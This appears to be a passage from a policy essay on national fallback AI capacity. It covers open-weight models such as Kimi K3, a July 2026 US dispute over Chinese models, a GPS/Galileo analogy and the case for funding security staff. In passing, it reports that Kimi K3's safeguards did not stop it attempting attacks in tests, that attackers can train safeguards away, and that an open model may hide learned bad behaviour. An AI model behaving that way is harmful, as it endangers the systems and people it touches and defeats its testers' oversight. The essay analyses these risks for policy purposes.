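The United Arab Emirates accepted US export terms and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips and the planned campus, which bring it closer to the frontier. This may be a good deal for a rich state already aligned with the United States, but it makes the country more exposed to changes in American policy. India has taken a cheaper approach, with its government supporting models such as Sarvam that are trained on Indian languages for use in health and education. However, India also relies on foreign chips and capital.

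Small countries could share a fallback AI system. *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its own supercomputers, including chips reserved for machine learning, under agreements between governments. Private firms that turn its forecasts into advice for particular customers mostly use American cloud services. A shared AI system could easily end up with the same split, where the public core is secure but hospitals reach it through software hosted in the United States. Member countries would also need rules for dividing capacity when they all lose access to foreign AI services at once.

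### Why open weights are an uncertain substitute

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government that has a model's weights controls the capability on its own terms, because no supplier can withdraw it. That is true of the copy the government already has. The paper also claims that open models have reached frontier performance, but this was not true for cyber work when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5, but not GPT-6 Astra, on simulated networks, and nobody has shown that it builds exploits as well as the closed models do.

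Much defensive work doesn't need the most capable models. Woodward and Rogoyski list sorting through logs, writing rules that detect attacks, deciding which patches to install first, and reviewing code. An operator that lost access to Mythos could still do all of these with a weaker model. It would lose most in searching for undiscovered flaws, which a weaker model may miss.

An open-weight fallback also gives defenders no head start, because attackers can download the same file on the same day and train its safeguards away. The government has to supply the access checks, filters and records that a closed developer would have provided. Publishers rarely release their training data, so testers can't fully rule out that a model learned to behave badly in some rare situation they didn't test.

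Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July and K3.1 Pro's on 4 November, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. A fallback stays within a few months of the frontier only if such releases continue, and China's draft export controls would require a licence for them. Woodward and Rogoyski report analysts' concern that the Chinese government might tighten its policy if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. If releases stopped, a government would still have any copy it had stored, but by the end of 2027 it might be as dated as a 2025 model is now.

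### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

The US government could also restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. In July it was reportedly considering limits, which some American companies supported and others opposed.

On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the Commerce Secretary and the president's science adviser on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator. It wanted safeguards to depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, rather than on whether its weights are published. It argued that American leadership requires strong American open-weight models and continued access to foreign ones that the rest of the world can already use.

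Two days later, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, IBM, the French developer Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. They also said that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the statement as first published, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski they were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

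There are serious reasons for limits. Nobody can recall published weights, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests, and the British cyber agency later found attackers using cheap open models. A flaw hidden in a foreign model could also spread into American infrastructure. But a US rule binds mainly American companies and people, so a security firm in Texas would lose the model while a criminal group abroad could keep using it. Limits would do more good before publication, but only China can impose those on a Chinese model.

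Both sides had money at stake. Free Chinese models compete with the models OpenAI and Anthropic sell. NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model. In a survey cited in the Little Tech Association's letter, nearly half of the Y Combinator companies that responded ran most of their AI work on open-weight models.

The letter also proposed a sensible compromise, under which government and infrastructure systems could face stricter rules for using a model that a company in a hostile state controls or operates remotely. These rules would not apply to published weights running on American machines, unless the foreign company kept some control, remote access or ability to see the data. A dependent state could adopt the same test for its own purchases. The test would rule out sending hospital data to Moonshot's servers in China but allow running Kimi K3 on a government machine.

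Moonshot published Kimi K3 and then K3.1 Pro despite the argument. A future American limit could still hurt foreign users if it barred American cloud companies from running Chinese models, or barred Hugging Face, the American site where most people download them, from distributing them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough hardware to run them.

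### GPS, Galileo and the price of a spare

Allies have paid to duplicate American systems before. The United States used to deliberately degrade the civilian signal of its GPS navigation satellites. It stopped in 2000, but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite its long alliance with the United States, Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars.

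Woodward and Rogoyski see a close parallel. A promise of continued service depends on the next government's willingness to keep it, so even friendly countries want a backup. They think the problem is worse for AI because the service belongs to companies that also answer to shareholders and creditors. The June order made the danger more concrete than a warning from Brussels could have.

Europe could finish its Galileo navigation satellites and then maintain them, because a satellite does much the same job for years after launch. An AI model falls behind in months, so Europe would have to keep developing new ones to stay at the frontier. Serving another million phones adds nothing to Galileo's costs, whereas every request to an AI model uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. A European model trained on American chips would also keep part of the dependence on the United States that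 it was meant to end.

A state can have a usable fallback AI model without building one, because Moonshot has published Kimi K3. Nobody ever published a working satellite system for others to copy. The experience with GPS is therefore a good reason for a state to own a fallback, but not to compete to build the most capable models.

### Whether basic security would protect more

Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say that a pound spent on basic infrastructure security "almost certainly buys more protection today" than a pound spent on training models. For nearly every country, that is reason enough to fund security instead of training. Even the $140 million for a single training run, excluding research, would pay 1,400 security technicians $100,000 each for a year, and the model would be obsolete by the next summer.

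The case for a modest fallback is more evenly balanced. The hardware for one copy costs as much as employing twenty or thirty technicians for a year. In a country where hospitals still run unpatched servers, the technicians should come first, because they would be useful every day while the fallback might sit idle for years. The June order is also a weak reason to hurry, because it lasted 18 days and left other American models available.

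The two kinds of spending overlap, though, because the same servers can sort logs and rank patches all year, which helps an operator that faces hundreds of fixes a month. A fallback that people use daily is also more likely to work in an emergency than one used only in rehearsals. So a wealthy state with decent basic security has good reason to buy a fallback now. A poorer state would do better to store the weights, which costs almost nothing, share the machines with its neighbours, and spend the rest of the money on staff and updates.
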